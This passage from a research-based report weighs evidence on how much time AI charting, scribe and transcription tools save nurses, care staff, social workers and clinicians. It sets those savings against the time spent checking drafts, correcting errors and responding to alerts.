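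Nurses rated their satisfaction with documentation at 6.7 out of 10 under the new system, up from 5.1, and reported fewer interruptions. Their satisfaction with the workplace did not change significantly on any of three scales. Fifteen minutes may be too little to change how people feel about a job with staff shortages and missed breaks, and eight weeks may be too soon to tell.

Nurses also rated their records as less complete after the change (2.8 out of 5, down from 3.3) and lower in quality (3.0, down from 3.4). Neither drop was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 13 tests, but they still treat the pattern as a possible downside of faster documentation. They did not audit the records. If nurses saved some of the time by leaving things out, the next shift may have had to find the missing information.

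### How reliable the German result is

The study had no control group, so anything else that made the second round of shifts lighter would look like an effect of the app. The researchers did not record how many residents each nurse had or how many colleagues were on duty. They relied on the homes' reports that staffing and bed numbers were generally stable and that there was no other big change to documentation between the two rounds.

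Documentation time varies a lot from one day to the next. More than half of the variation in the study came from neither the nurse nor the home, which leaves the particular shift. A resident's fall or transfer to hospital, for example, can add a lot of writing. These differences should mostly cancel out in an average over 44 nurses, but they make individual results hard to interpret. One nurse documented for 86 minutes less on the second shift and another for 33 minutes more. With only one shift before and one after, it is impossible to tell whether the app suited the first nurse better or she simply had more to document on her first shift.

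All the observers were voize employees hired for the study. They had no financial incentive tied to the results, and researchers at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, trained them. But they knew which shifts involved the app, and they had to judge when a nurse who was dictating on the move had finished. Adjusting for differences between observers did not materially change the result, but this would not detect a bias they all shared. The researchers did not calculate how closely observers agreed in the field. The first author, Katja Schwabe, also works for voize, and the other four are at Charité. Germany's research ministry funded the project.

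The eight dropouts matter less than the fact that the nurses were volunteers, in homes that had already decided to introduce voize. Most of the dropouts left because of long-term illness or because they resigned, and they were younger and less experienced than those who stayed. However, average documentation time after the change was 38.8 minutes among the 44 who completed the study, almost the same as the 39.1 in the full analysis.

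Disinfecting the phone could also reduce the saving, because observers counted it only when it was directly connected with documentation. If a nurse cleaned her phone ten more times in a shift, at 30 seconds each, she would lose five of the 15 minutes saved.

However, the nurses had only partly switched to the app. Three-quarters of the 44 used it daily, but only 18 named it as their main way of documenting, and 25 still named the computer. Nurses might save more time as they use the app more, unless the entries they still type are the ones that dictation handles badly.

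It is reasonable to believe the app saved these nurses some time. A shared bias would have to be large to produce a 28% reduction on its own, and the result held up under different statistical assumptions. The true saving is probably somewhat below 15 minutes, because of the study's design and because it did not count cleaning.

The observers watched each nurse for the whole shift but timed only documentation, so how the nurses used the saved time is unknown. Recording time with residents as well would have been more work for the observers, but it would have shown whether nurses spent any of the saved time with residents.

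### Care assistants and home carers

The German study included only nurses who had completed three years of nursing training, so its result does not cover care assistants. Care assistants also keep different records, with many short entries that much care home software already reduces to a few taps.

Malley, Westwood and colleagues (2026), in *A rapid evaluation of the implementation of Digital Social Care Records*, studied digital care record software in England. This software is not AI, but it is what AI charting would have to improve on. The researchers interviewed leaders at 19 care homes and 11 home care companies, then 30 care staff and 23 people who receive care or their relatives. Interviewees thought tapping icons was quicker than writing and easier for staff with limited English, but that writing allowed more detail. The researchers did not time either method, and they found no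 provider that had systematically analysed how digital records affected its finances.

If the interviewees are right about the icons, dictation would help little with the most common entries. A carer who can record a cup of tea with two taps gains nothing by saying it aloud and then checking the draft. Dictation is more likely to help with entries that take several sentences, such as a fall or a change of mood, and to help staff who speak English more easily than they write it. Some of those staff may have accents that speech recognition handles less well, so they would have more corrections to make.

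Malley and colleagues found that when software could not work offline, unreliable internet, especially in rural areas, led to workarounds that strained care routines. Providers also worried about how clients would see staff using a phone during a visit. Home carers have both problems because they work in other people's houses and depend on the signal there.

There is even less evidence about how much time AI could save in home care. The National Council on Aging's *Reimagining home care work with AI* is one of three American reports that map the uses of AI across 40 responsibilities of home care workers and agencies and collect the views of people in the field. The reports are useful for finding tasks to test, but they don't show how many minutes a carer would save per visit.

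A rough calculation suggests AI would save home carers little time. Suppose a home carer makes 12 visits a day and spends two minutes on the log for each, or 24 minutes a day. If AI cut that by 28%, as in the German homes, she would save just under seven minutes, or about 34 seconds per visit. It would be hard to do much with time in such small pieces. She could instead dictate the log on the way to the next house, which would free the full two minutes during the visit. But if her employer doesn't pay for travel between visits, she would be doing the paperwork in her own time.

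### Social workers and Magic Notes

Social workers assess what help people need, arrange it, and step in when a child or adult is at risk. They write case notes, assessments and reports, mostly in prose and often based on a long conversation, so their records are more like a doctor's notes than a nurse's flowsheet.

Social workers also have far more writing to do. In a British Association of Social Workers survey, 350 social workers reported working an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 spent at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. The figures appear in Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education. They are the social workers' own estimates, so the true amount of paperwork may be lower, but it would still be a much larger share of the week than the German nurses' 11%.

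The best-known tool in British social work is Magic Notes, made by Beam. It records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and suggested actions, following prompts agreed with the council. According to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, 85 UK councils were using it by early 2025. Beam commissioned two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute to evaluate the tool. They analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff at three English councils between April and September 2024, and interviewed 11 of them. Staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5, and several interviewees said it greatly reduced their writing.

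One of the three councils, Swindon, also supplied times for Care Act assessments, which establish what support an adult needs. The average length of the assessment conversation fell from 90 to 35 minutes, and the time spent on follow-up case notes fell from four hours to an hour and a half, reducing the total from five and a half hours to just over two.

More than a quarter of that saving, 55 of the 205 minutes, came from shortening the conversation, the time with people that the tool is supposed to protect. A shorter conversation might lose nothing of value if social workers used to spend much of the meeting writing while the other person waited, but that person loses out if social workers now ask fewer questions. Community Care does not explain how Swindon timed the conversations or whether the cases before and after were equally complicated.

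Other councils report savings of several hours a week:

- In Somerset, 20 staff took part in a pilot, and practitioners saved about 11 hours a week each on average, according to Workplace Journal's *Somerset Council rolls out AI to cut admin for social workers* (2025).
- In Kingston, social workers reported spending 50 to 60% less time on notes and assessments. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* adds that the write-up of a supervision meeting fell from 40 minutes to under ten.
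- In Dumfries and Galloway, in south-west Scotland, an adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week on average, its social work director Stephen Morgan said in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

These figures are much larger than any from a controlled study of doctors. Practitioners in the Wisconsin trial saved about 20 minutes on notes per eight-hour day, or less than two hours in a five-day week. Social workers have more paperwork, so they could plausibly save more. But the 11 hours reported in Somerset would be 38% of the 29 hours social workers report spending on paperwork, and none of these British councils had a comparison group. The German nurses estimated their saving at twice what observers recorded. If Somerset's practitioners overestimated by as much, they saved five or six hours, which would still be the largest saving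 in any of these professions.

The average time saved in a pilot is also a poor guide to the savings across a whole workforce. Dumfries and Galloway gave 1,100 staff compulsory training but let them choose whether to use the tool. About 300 became regular users. If each of them saved nine hours a week, the average across everyone trained would be about two and a half hours, before subtracting training time.

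Before the pilot, the council had found that its children and families staff were working nine unpaid hours a week. Saving nine hours would, at best, let people like them go home on time. Research in Practice warns that, across the profession, a net saving may shorten long working weeks without adding any time with families. Morgan said the council was not trying to cut costs and, after a year of full use, would repeat its study of how staff spend their time. The repeat study will be more informative than the pilot figure, especially if it separates users from non-users.

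Some councils have financial reasons to find a saving. Solihull set a savings target of £50,000 for the full introduction of Magic Notes, according to *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, a case study by CIPFA, the public finance accountants' body. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the independent Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in the CELCIS webinar that councils often buy these tools because they are short of resources, so their evaluations concentrate on efficiency and neglect the quality of the records.

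One of the few savings backed by a time audit comes from a different kind of tool, a search function North Yorkshire built that reads a child's whole file and answers questions in everyday language. Research in Practice reports that finding a safety plan took ten seconds with it, down from an average of three minutes. A social worker who did five such searches a day would save about 14 minutes. She would have nothing to type up or file, but would still need to check that the plan is current. The search function costs much more to set up and run than off-the-shelf products because it has to index everything in the system.

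### What social workers say about editing

The Ada Lovelace Institute's research on AI transcription in social work covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and included 39 interviews. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with council managers and experts from industry and universities. The research did not time anyone's work, but it shows much better than the council pilots how widely experiences differ.

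Some social workers told Bruff's team that they had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. The difference was partly due to how they checked the drafts. Some skimmed the text for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, writes that some spent hours checking (Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*).

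The social workers who checked carefully had good reasons. One found that the software had recorded symptoms of suicidal thinking, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. Others found wrong names, or records that focused on the weather and pets rather than a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. None of the interviewees thought such errors had got past their own checks, but some had seen what they believed were AI errors in colleagues' records. The interviews don't show whether those who checked quickly were efficient or were missing errors, so some of the largest reported time savings may come from the least checking.

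Interviewees in the Turing evaluation had similar complaints, including misspelled names, repetition, and assumptions about what a person needed or understood. The software sometimes took a long time to process edits. One interviewee said that colleagues had tried the software in team meetings about several clients, where it missed information that they could not recover by editing.

Some people benefit from the tool even if they have to edit its drafts heavily. A social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis used to need up to a couple of days to get an assessment right. She now talks through her reasoning in a 20-minute recording, waits two minutes for the draft and corrects it, and estimates that this at least halves the work. A colleague who writes easily might not want the extra work of recording, so the same tool could save her a day and her colleague very little.

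Councils cannot simply recover the time by telling staff to check less. Jed Meers of the University of York, who also spoke in the CELCIS webinar, described an experiment in which carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. Each read one of three versions, chosen at random: the social worker took notes by hand, AI wrote a summary that the social worker checked, or AI wrote a summary with no mention of a check. Support was broadly similar for the first two versions, but ratings on almost every question about fairness were much lower for the third.

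Social workers also choose not to record some conversations. Some told the institute that a recording device made children uncomfortable, particularly those with bad memories of police interviews. Others would not use one with a person who had paranoia. Some councils ban the tools in formal legal processes, and some police forces ban them in joint meetings. AI may therefore save social workers the least time in sensitive cases, where they write their most careful records.

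More than 400 people at 22 councils tested Minute, the British government's transcription tool. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that some users said they had halved their note-taking time, and that one council estimated the tool cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%. *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* claims that Minute saved an hour on the minutes of a one-hour meeting in an earlier central government test, but the government had not yet published the analysis when it released the figure.

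Minute's successor, Local Transcribe, may provide better numbers. In *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) describes plans to measure how long officers spend on case notes, and how backlogs build up, before they get the tool and during its first months of use. Housing officers will get it first. The ministry plans to extend it to other frontline services during 2027, and lists adult and children's social care among councils' priorities.

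## How much of the saving does checking use up?

Someone has to check an AI draft before it enters a patient's record, and how long this takes can determine whether the tool saves any time. Doctors and nurses can skim the draft or check it line by line. Social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute were divided between the same two approaches.

### What a clinician does before signing

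A clinician has to check a draft against her memory of the encounter, looking for errors and omissions, then correct and sign it. Cardiologists who tried a scribe in Dutch write in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that the clinician remains fully responsible for what she signs, however strange the error. Their scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care.

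Omissions are harder to catch than obvious errors, because nothing on the page points to them and the surrounding text can read perfectly well. To find one, the clinician has to recall the conversation, which gets harder after she has seen three more patients. Omissions are slightly easier to spot in a flowsheet, where a missing entry leaves an empty cell. But nurses leave many cells empty for good reason, so a blank is only a weak clue.

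Some of the information missing from a scribe's notes never reached the software. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 encounters from a deployed scribe. Most of the team were employees or interns at Abridge, which appears to make the scribe. The paper estimates that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one addition that the model's input did not support, such as a recent test result nobody mentioned aloud. Even with a flawless scribe, clinicians would still have to add these details from memory.

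Most edits concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one category. Only 7% changed the tone or the degree of certainty.

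In a companion study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians explained their edits. They noted which symptoms the patient had denied, which the drafts often left out. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, and others stated a possible diagnosis as definite. Clinicians also added detail that insurers demand, such as how many weeks of physiotherapy a patient had tried before surgery. They would have had to type that detail without the AI scribe too, so it isn't extra work, but it limits how much typing the scribe can save.

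### How many notes contain errors

Physicians in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. These scores exclude any errors the physicians didn't notice.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at UC Davis to rate drafts of their own notes. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained a hallucination (information the AI made up), and 9.3% got information from the visit wrong or credited it to the wrong person. The physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a doctor who used the scribe for 20 visits a day would see about one such draft a day.

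A stricter method of counting errors gives similar results, but the results depend heavily on the method. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, mostly recorded with actors or written for research, through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. An AI model listed possible errors, then the same model and one from another developer tried to refute each of the more important ones. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Some of these errors were serious. In a consultation about chest pain, the note recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

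Fox and colleagues' most useful finding is that the number of errors found depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. When they kept the model and the evidence the same but told the reviewer to be lenient, the share of suspected errors that it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error. A hospital therefore learns very little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless it knows how each vendor counted errors. Fox works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, and has an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation.

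The scribes had no patient record to work from, so they probably did worse than they would in a hospital. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, details that a record could have supplied, lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, against 54 to 86% in the earlier human audits that Fox and colleagues review. The low share may partly reflect the use of AI reviewers. A companion paper from the same research programme, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that AI models are much better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. The share of notes with omissions was similar, at 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' study and 18% at UC Davis. Both figures are probably too low, because physicians who rate their own drafts can miss omissions too.

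A vendor's error rates can sound far lower because they are counted per sentence rather than per note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) comes from Tortus AI, which makes a scribe. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations significant. If hallucinations fall at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence means that about 31% of 25-sentence notes contain at least one.

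Ontario's auditor general reported how many AI scribes made errors in tests on simulated visits. The province had tested 20 scribes before it recommended them to doctors in 2024. Nine invented clinical information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed details about mental health, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. All 20 made at least one error, though JMIR reports that physicians pushed back on the audit. These figures count products with any error, however many each made, so they don't show how often a doctor would meet an error. They also describe products that are more than two years old.

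Doctors also make errors in the notes they type. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same encounters. The tool's effect on accuracy is the difference between a checked draft and an ordinary note, which few researchers measure. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies of scribes, which found that formal accuracy audits were rare. Most published time savings therefore come without evidence that the notes stayed as accurate.

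### What reviewers catch and what they miss

Clinicians change most drafts, but usually not by much. At UC Davis, they changed a median of 9% of the words, though averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the notes for which the vendor had data, 14.9% went into the record unedited. Physicians may have read some of these notes and found nothing to change, since 68% of the drafts that physicians rated had no faults to correct.

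Larger samples suggest more rewriting. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 drafted sections of notes with the versions clinicians kept. Clinicians inserted an average of 40 words per section, which would take 46 seconds to type at 52 words a minute. Many notes have more than one drafted section, but some of the words probably came from templates, which take a second to paste.

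Editing a draft doesn't always improve it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians supervised an experimental Google system that questions patients and writes up the consultation. They often edited the notes, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. In a Korean study of emergency discharge notes, described by JUCM, untouched drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, drafts edited by physicians scored 4.23, and notes written by hand scored 4.03. The physicians may have cut text they thought unnecessary, which would lower completeness without making the notes worse.

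The best evidence on missed errors comes from a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, summarised in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. Wrong expansions are easier to miss because they are real medical terms in places where a medical term belongs, whereas someone who knows the patient will notice an unsupported claim. Raters judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be serious, but with only 58 drafts, the trial could easily have missed a rare dangerous one.

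Automation bias is the habit of accepting a computer's suggestion despite other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

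Checking a note should be easier than judging a mammogram, because the clinician was in the room and mammograms are often ambiguous. The experiment also did not test whether people check less after months of good drafts. This is plausible, since a physician who has read 50 clean drafts has less reason to read the 51st closely, but showing it would require measuring the same clinicians repeatedly. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes that go unedited as an early sign of reduced checking.

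Fox and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their own checks. They showed two clinicians 46 suspected errors, some of which the AI reviewers had upheld and some of which they had rejected. The clinicians called 45 of them genuine. Either nearly all of them were genuine, or people who are asked to confirm an error tend to confirm it.

### Where the time went in the simulation

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a 69% cut in documentation time in simulated primary care visits, from 329 to 100 seconds per encounter. It counted typing, handwriting and pasting as documentation, but not reading. Checking is mostly reading, so the measured saving doesn't account for most of the time spent checking.

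Other measurements in the same study reflected the time spent checking. With the scribe, time spent scrolling rose from 10 to 40 seconds. The time between the end of the conversation and the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Physicians typed for 135 of the 155 seconds without the scribe and 99 of the 209 seconds with it. That leaves about 110 seconds with the scribe for waiting for the draft (29 seconds), reading it and pasting it into the record.

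The whole encounter took 861 seconds with the scribe and 923 without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.44). Taken at face value, the scribe cut documentation by 229 seconds but shortened the encounter by only 62. This is partly because physicians without a scribe did more than half of their typing while the patient was still there, so removing it freed little time. The rest of the saving was used up by work after the visit.

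Only nine physicians took part, and they saw different invented patients with and without the scribe. The scribes did not connect to the record, so physicians had to paste text into it. But the physicians who typed could not use the text shortcuts they might normally use, which made typing look slower than it is.

### Longer notes and the people who read them

van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 12 Dutch GPs and GP trainees for two days without a scribe and two days with one, over 535 consultations. Documentation time fell by 42.7 seconds per consultation (95% confidence interval 31 to 56), and total consultation time did not change significantly. Almost all the GPs had to type the physical examination themselves because the scribe summarised it wrongly, and most reviewed and adjusted nearly every summary. The 42.7 seconds is what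 remained after that work.

The notes also got longer. The plan section grew by 57%, while the number of plan items in it grew by only 18%, so each item took about a third more words. The notes also recorded 20% fewer symptoms. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes another study with the same combination of modest savings and longer notes.

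In general practice, a GP usually reads the extra text at the next visit, but on a hospital ward nurses read it too, because they look in the doctors' notes for the plan. In a Singapore study by Sumner and colleagues, nurses spent 104 minutes of a day shift reading records. If scribes made those records 10% longer and reading time grew in proportion, each nurse would lose about ten minutes a shift, half of what AI charting saved nurses at Bon Secours Mercy. The real loss is probably smaller, since nurses skim and much of what they read is flowsheets rather than doctors' notes. But the doctors' time study would not include any of this loss.

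Doctors can prevent this by trimming the draft, but that takes their own time. One clinician Guo and colleagues interviewed called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy", and several shortened them for the sake of other readers.

Nurses may still gain if the note arrives sooner. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland after simulated ward rounds with a scribe. One often had to tell nurses and physiotherapists the plan in person because the note wasn't written yet, and thought that with the scribe everyone could know the plan from 8 am. Another said that checking "creates another job" but expected to save time overall. A third suggested that one doctor could check and print all the notes while the others got on with urgent work. This would save time, but a checker who wasn't at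 the bedside couldn't compare the note with their own memory of the conversation.

### When a draft pays for its own checking

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which put the typing of 248 notes at about 17 hours, estimated that reading the drafts would take 3.1 hours. The doctors also added 18,140 words, which would take another 5.8 hours to type at the same 52 words a minute. Reading and adding would therefore use up roughly 51% of the saving, not counting time spent thinking about whether the drafts were right.

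The same sum works for a single entry:

net time saved per entry = time saved on drafting − review time − (error rate × correction time)

The error rate here is the share of entries that need correcting. The table uses invented numbers for two ordinary cases, a clinic note of about 200 words and a flowsheet entry that a nurse already on the right screen could make with one click.

| Item | Clinic note | Flowsheet entry |
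|---|---|---|
| Time saved on drafting | 240 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Review time | 60 seconds | 1 second |
| Error rate | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 |
| Correction time | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Average correction per entry | 30 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Net time saved | 150 seconds | −0.5 seconds |

For the clinic note, the doctor could spend three and a half minutes on review before the saving disappeared, and she would still save time if every draft needed correcting. The flowsheet entry loses the nurse time, even though she reads it in one second and its error rate is much lower than the note's. To break even, no more than one entry in 30 could be wrong, but Corbeil and colleagues' best model got about one in 12 wrong.

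The calculation also leaves out speaking time. In the hypothetical shift used earlier to illustrate net time saved, 20 recordings produced 240 entries, with three seconds of talking per entry, which is longer than the click.

AI charting can still save nurses time, because few entries take only two seconds. In that invented shift, each drafted entry saved 15 seconds, most of which the nurse would have spent finding the right screen, scrolling to the row and remembering a value from ten minutes ago. The tool therefore helps most with entries that nurses make away from a computer or that are scattered over many screens. It helps least with rows of routine checks on a screen that is already open, where a macro is faster. In German care homes, where nurses used the app on a phone, reviewing time rose by less than a minute a shift.

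### Skipping the check, and making it cheaper

Clinicians can always save more time by not checking the AI's output. Skipping the check raises the saving on the clinic note from 150 to 240 seconds. On the flowsheet entry, where the tool with checking is slightly slower than clicking, it produces a gain of two seconds, so a nurse can save time there only by filing entries she hasn't read. The temptation to skip checking is greatest on tasks like this, where the tool helps least. Whoever relies on the entry later bears the risk of an error, and an evaluation of documentation time would count the skipped check as time saved.

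Staff can't leave the checking to regulators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. This leaves the clinician's signature as the main safeguard, and several ideas could make the check before signing quicker.

Linking each drafted entry to the matching moment in the recording would let the clinician check it without relying on memory. This should help with false statements but not with omissions, because a missing entry has no link to click. It also fails when the recording itself is misleading. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter mistakes into the note and another carried 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would follow the link and hear the same mistake.

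A second AI could check the note for omissions. Models do badly when asked directly whether anything is missing, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a method in which the checker lists the facts in the conversation and then looks for each one in the note. This recovers much of the lost performance, though it still fails when an omitted fact appears in another form elsewhere in the note. The clinician would also have to spend time reading the checker's warnings.

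Video could prevent some errors. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as audio documented simulated medication histories and got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, only ten of them by omission. In one of the other errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. Some patients may refuse to be filmed, and a simulation can't show how many.

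Confidence flags mark the passages the software rates as least certain, so that the clinician can read those closely and skim the rest. Their value depends on the threshold for flagging. Under the lenient standard in Fox and colleagues' experiment, nearly every note would carry a flag, and staff would soon ignore them. If the software flagged too little, the unmarked passages would look safer than they are, which invites the kind of trust that misled the radiologists. Fox and colleagues also found scribes filling gaps with invented details when they should have flagged them, so the software may not reliably identify its own uncertain passages.

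Sampling takes the least time of these ideas. UC Davis physicians needed a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey about a draft, so rating 20 would take each of them about 13 minutes, plus the time to read the drafts. Even so, they completed only 356 of the 620 ratings the hospital had asked for. Sampling can show which kinds of entry are almost never wrong, though it can't correct errors in notes that nobody sampled. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's original drafts with the records clinicians signed to find out what reviewers miss. If this showed that entries for hourly safety checks were reliable, for example, a hospital could let nurses skim them and spend the time saved on drug doses and allergies.

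## Do alerts, drafted messages and remote nurses remove work or add it?

Many of the AI tools that nurses encounter warn that a patient may be getting worse, draft replies to messages, or work out how many nurses a ward needs, rather than write records. Checking their output still takes time, but it often matters more that a tool may save one person time while giving someone else an extra task.

Duke University's endocrinology division shifted work from doctors to nurses before it used AI. Hundreds of patient messages arrived each week through an online portal and went straight to doctors and advanced practice clinicians, although many were about scheduling or forms. The division set up a team of nurses to open every message, answer what they could and forward the rest. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, this protected the doctors but moved a substantial workload to the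 nurses, and backlogs grew. Measuring only the doctors' time would have shown a benefit and missed the nurses' extra work.

| Tool | Work it removes | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Spotting a trend in the record (nurses, doctors) | Stopping to assess the patient (nurses) |
| Camera monitoring | Sitting with a patient who might fall (care assistants) | Going to the room when an observer calls (nurses) |
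| Drafted reply | Typing (whoever answers) | Reading and correcting the draft (the same person) |
| Virtual nurse | Admission and discharge interviews (bedside nurses) | The same interviews (remote nurses), plus setting up the call (bedside nurses) |
| Staffing software | Building the rota (managers) | Disputing shifts and scores (nurses) |

### Sepsis alerts and cameras

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage the organs within hours. Older warning scores add up points using fixed rules, while newer models learn patterns from past patients. Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise gave Hagland the example of a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm might sound only at 125, but a model can detect the rise earlier and combine it with a borderline fever, a triage nurse's typed note about vomiting, and a past cancer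 that the patient forgot to mention.

The software saves someone from piecing all that together. But an alert also creates an urgent task, since a nurse has to leave what she is doing, examine the patient, repeat the vital signs and perhaps call a doctor. If the patient turns out to be well, all of this is extra work.

When sepsis is uncommon among the patients monitored, most alerts will be false even if the model is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so 86% are false. At ten minutes per alert, nurses spend 19 hours responding, or about 71 minutes for each case found. These alerts add to nurses' work, though responding could be an excellent use of their time if earlier treatment saves lives.

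There is little published evidence on how many alerts staff receive per shift, what share are false, or how many minutes each response takes. Gong and colleagues found that decision-support software had mixed effects on workload or increased it, and rated the certainty of this evidence very low. They also cite a test of a model that predicts sepsis in children, in which staff reported more work and alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alarms. These studies measured how demanding the work felt, so they don't show how long staff spend responding to alerts. Nurses interviewed for the Associated Press article *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* also complained of false alarms.

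Software that helps nurses choose diagnoses and plan care has had even less testing. *Capabilities of computerized decision support systems supporting the nursing process* (Abi Khalil, Saab and colleagues, 2025) found 21 such systems for hospitals. Researchers had evaluated only four after they were introduced, and none of the evaluations reported patient outcomes.

Some evidence suggests that warnings lead to earlier care. In slides for a conference talk, Rossetti (2026) discusses a trial of the CONCERN early-warning system in which staff escalated care earlier, and this affected patients' outcomes. CONCERN uses patterns in nurses' charting, such as extra vital signs taken because a nurse is worried, so it needs no new data entry. Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology. Earlier escalation brings work forward, and it reduces total work only if enough patients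 then avoid a long stay in intensive care.

A hospital can also have remote nurses check alerts first. Becker's Hospital Review's *Virtual nursing at 10 systems* describes a hospital group whose remote nurses use AI in the EHR to look for sepsis and, by the group's own account, now catch it two to four hours earlier. If they also dismiss the false alerts, bedside nurses face fewer interruptions, although the hospital still pays someone to check the alerts.

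Hospitals often ask a member of staff to sit with a confused patient who might get up and fall. With camera monitoring, one observer in another room can watch several patients, sometimes with software that detects movement, and can speak to them through a loudspeaker or phone the nurse. The observer can't steady a patient, so a nurse often has to go to the bedside.

Muir, Maye and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients*, collected nurses' accounts of this arrangement. One complained of an observer "calling me 50 times". Another said some observers called every time a patient moved, and others said observers called too late or not at all. But several valued the extra pair of eyes, and one said her unit had no sitters to replace.

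If a nurse gets ten calls a shift and each takes three minutes, she spends 30 minutes on them, more than AI charting saved the average nurse at Bon Secours Mercy. But the hospital saves up to 12 hours of a sitter's time per patient, minus the share of the observer's time spent on that patient. Total work can therefore drop a great deal while the nurse's work rises. On a unit that never had sitters, all the calls are extra work, though a call that prevents a fall saves the nurse the examination, phone calls and paperwork that would have followed.

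### Who answers the patient's message

Some EHRs now use a language model to draft replies to patients' portal messages. The person answering can start from the draft or a blank page. The draft saves typing but adds a second text to read. In a 2024 study at the University of California, San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, physicians with drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying.

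Later results are a little better. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used EHR logs to follow 75 staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff started from the AI draft 19.4% of the time. Those replies took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

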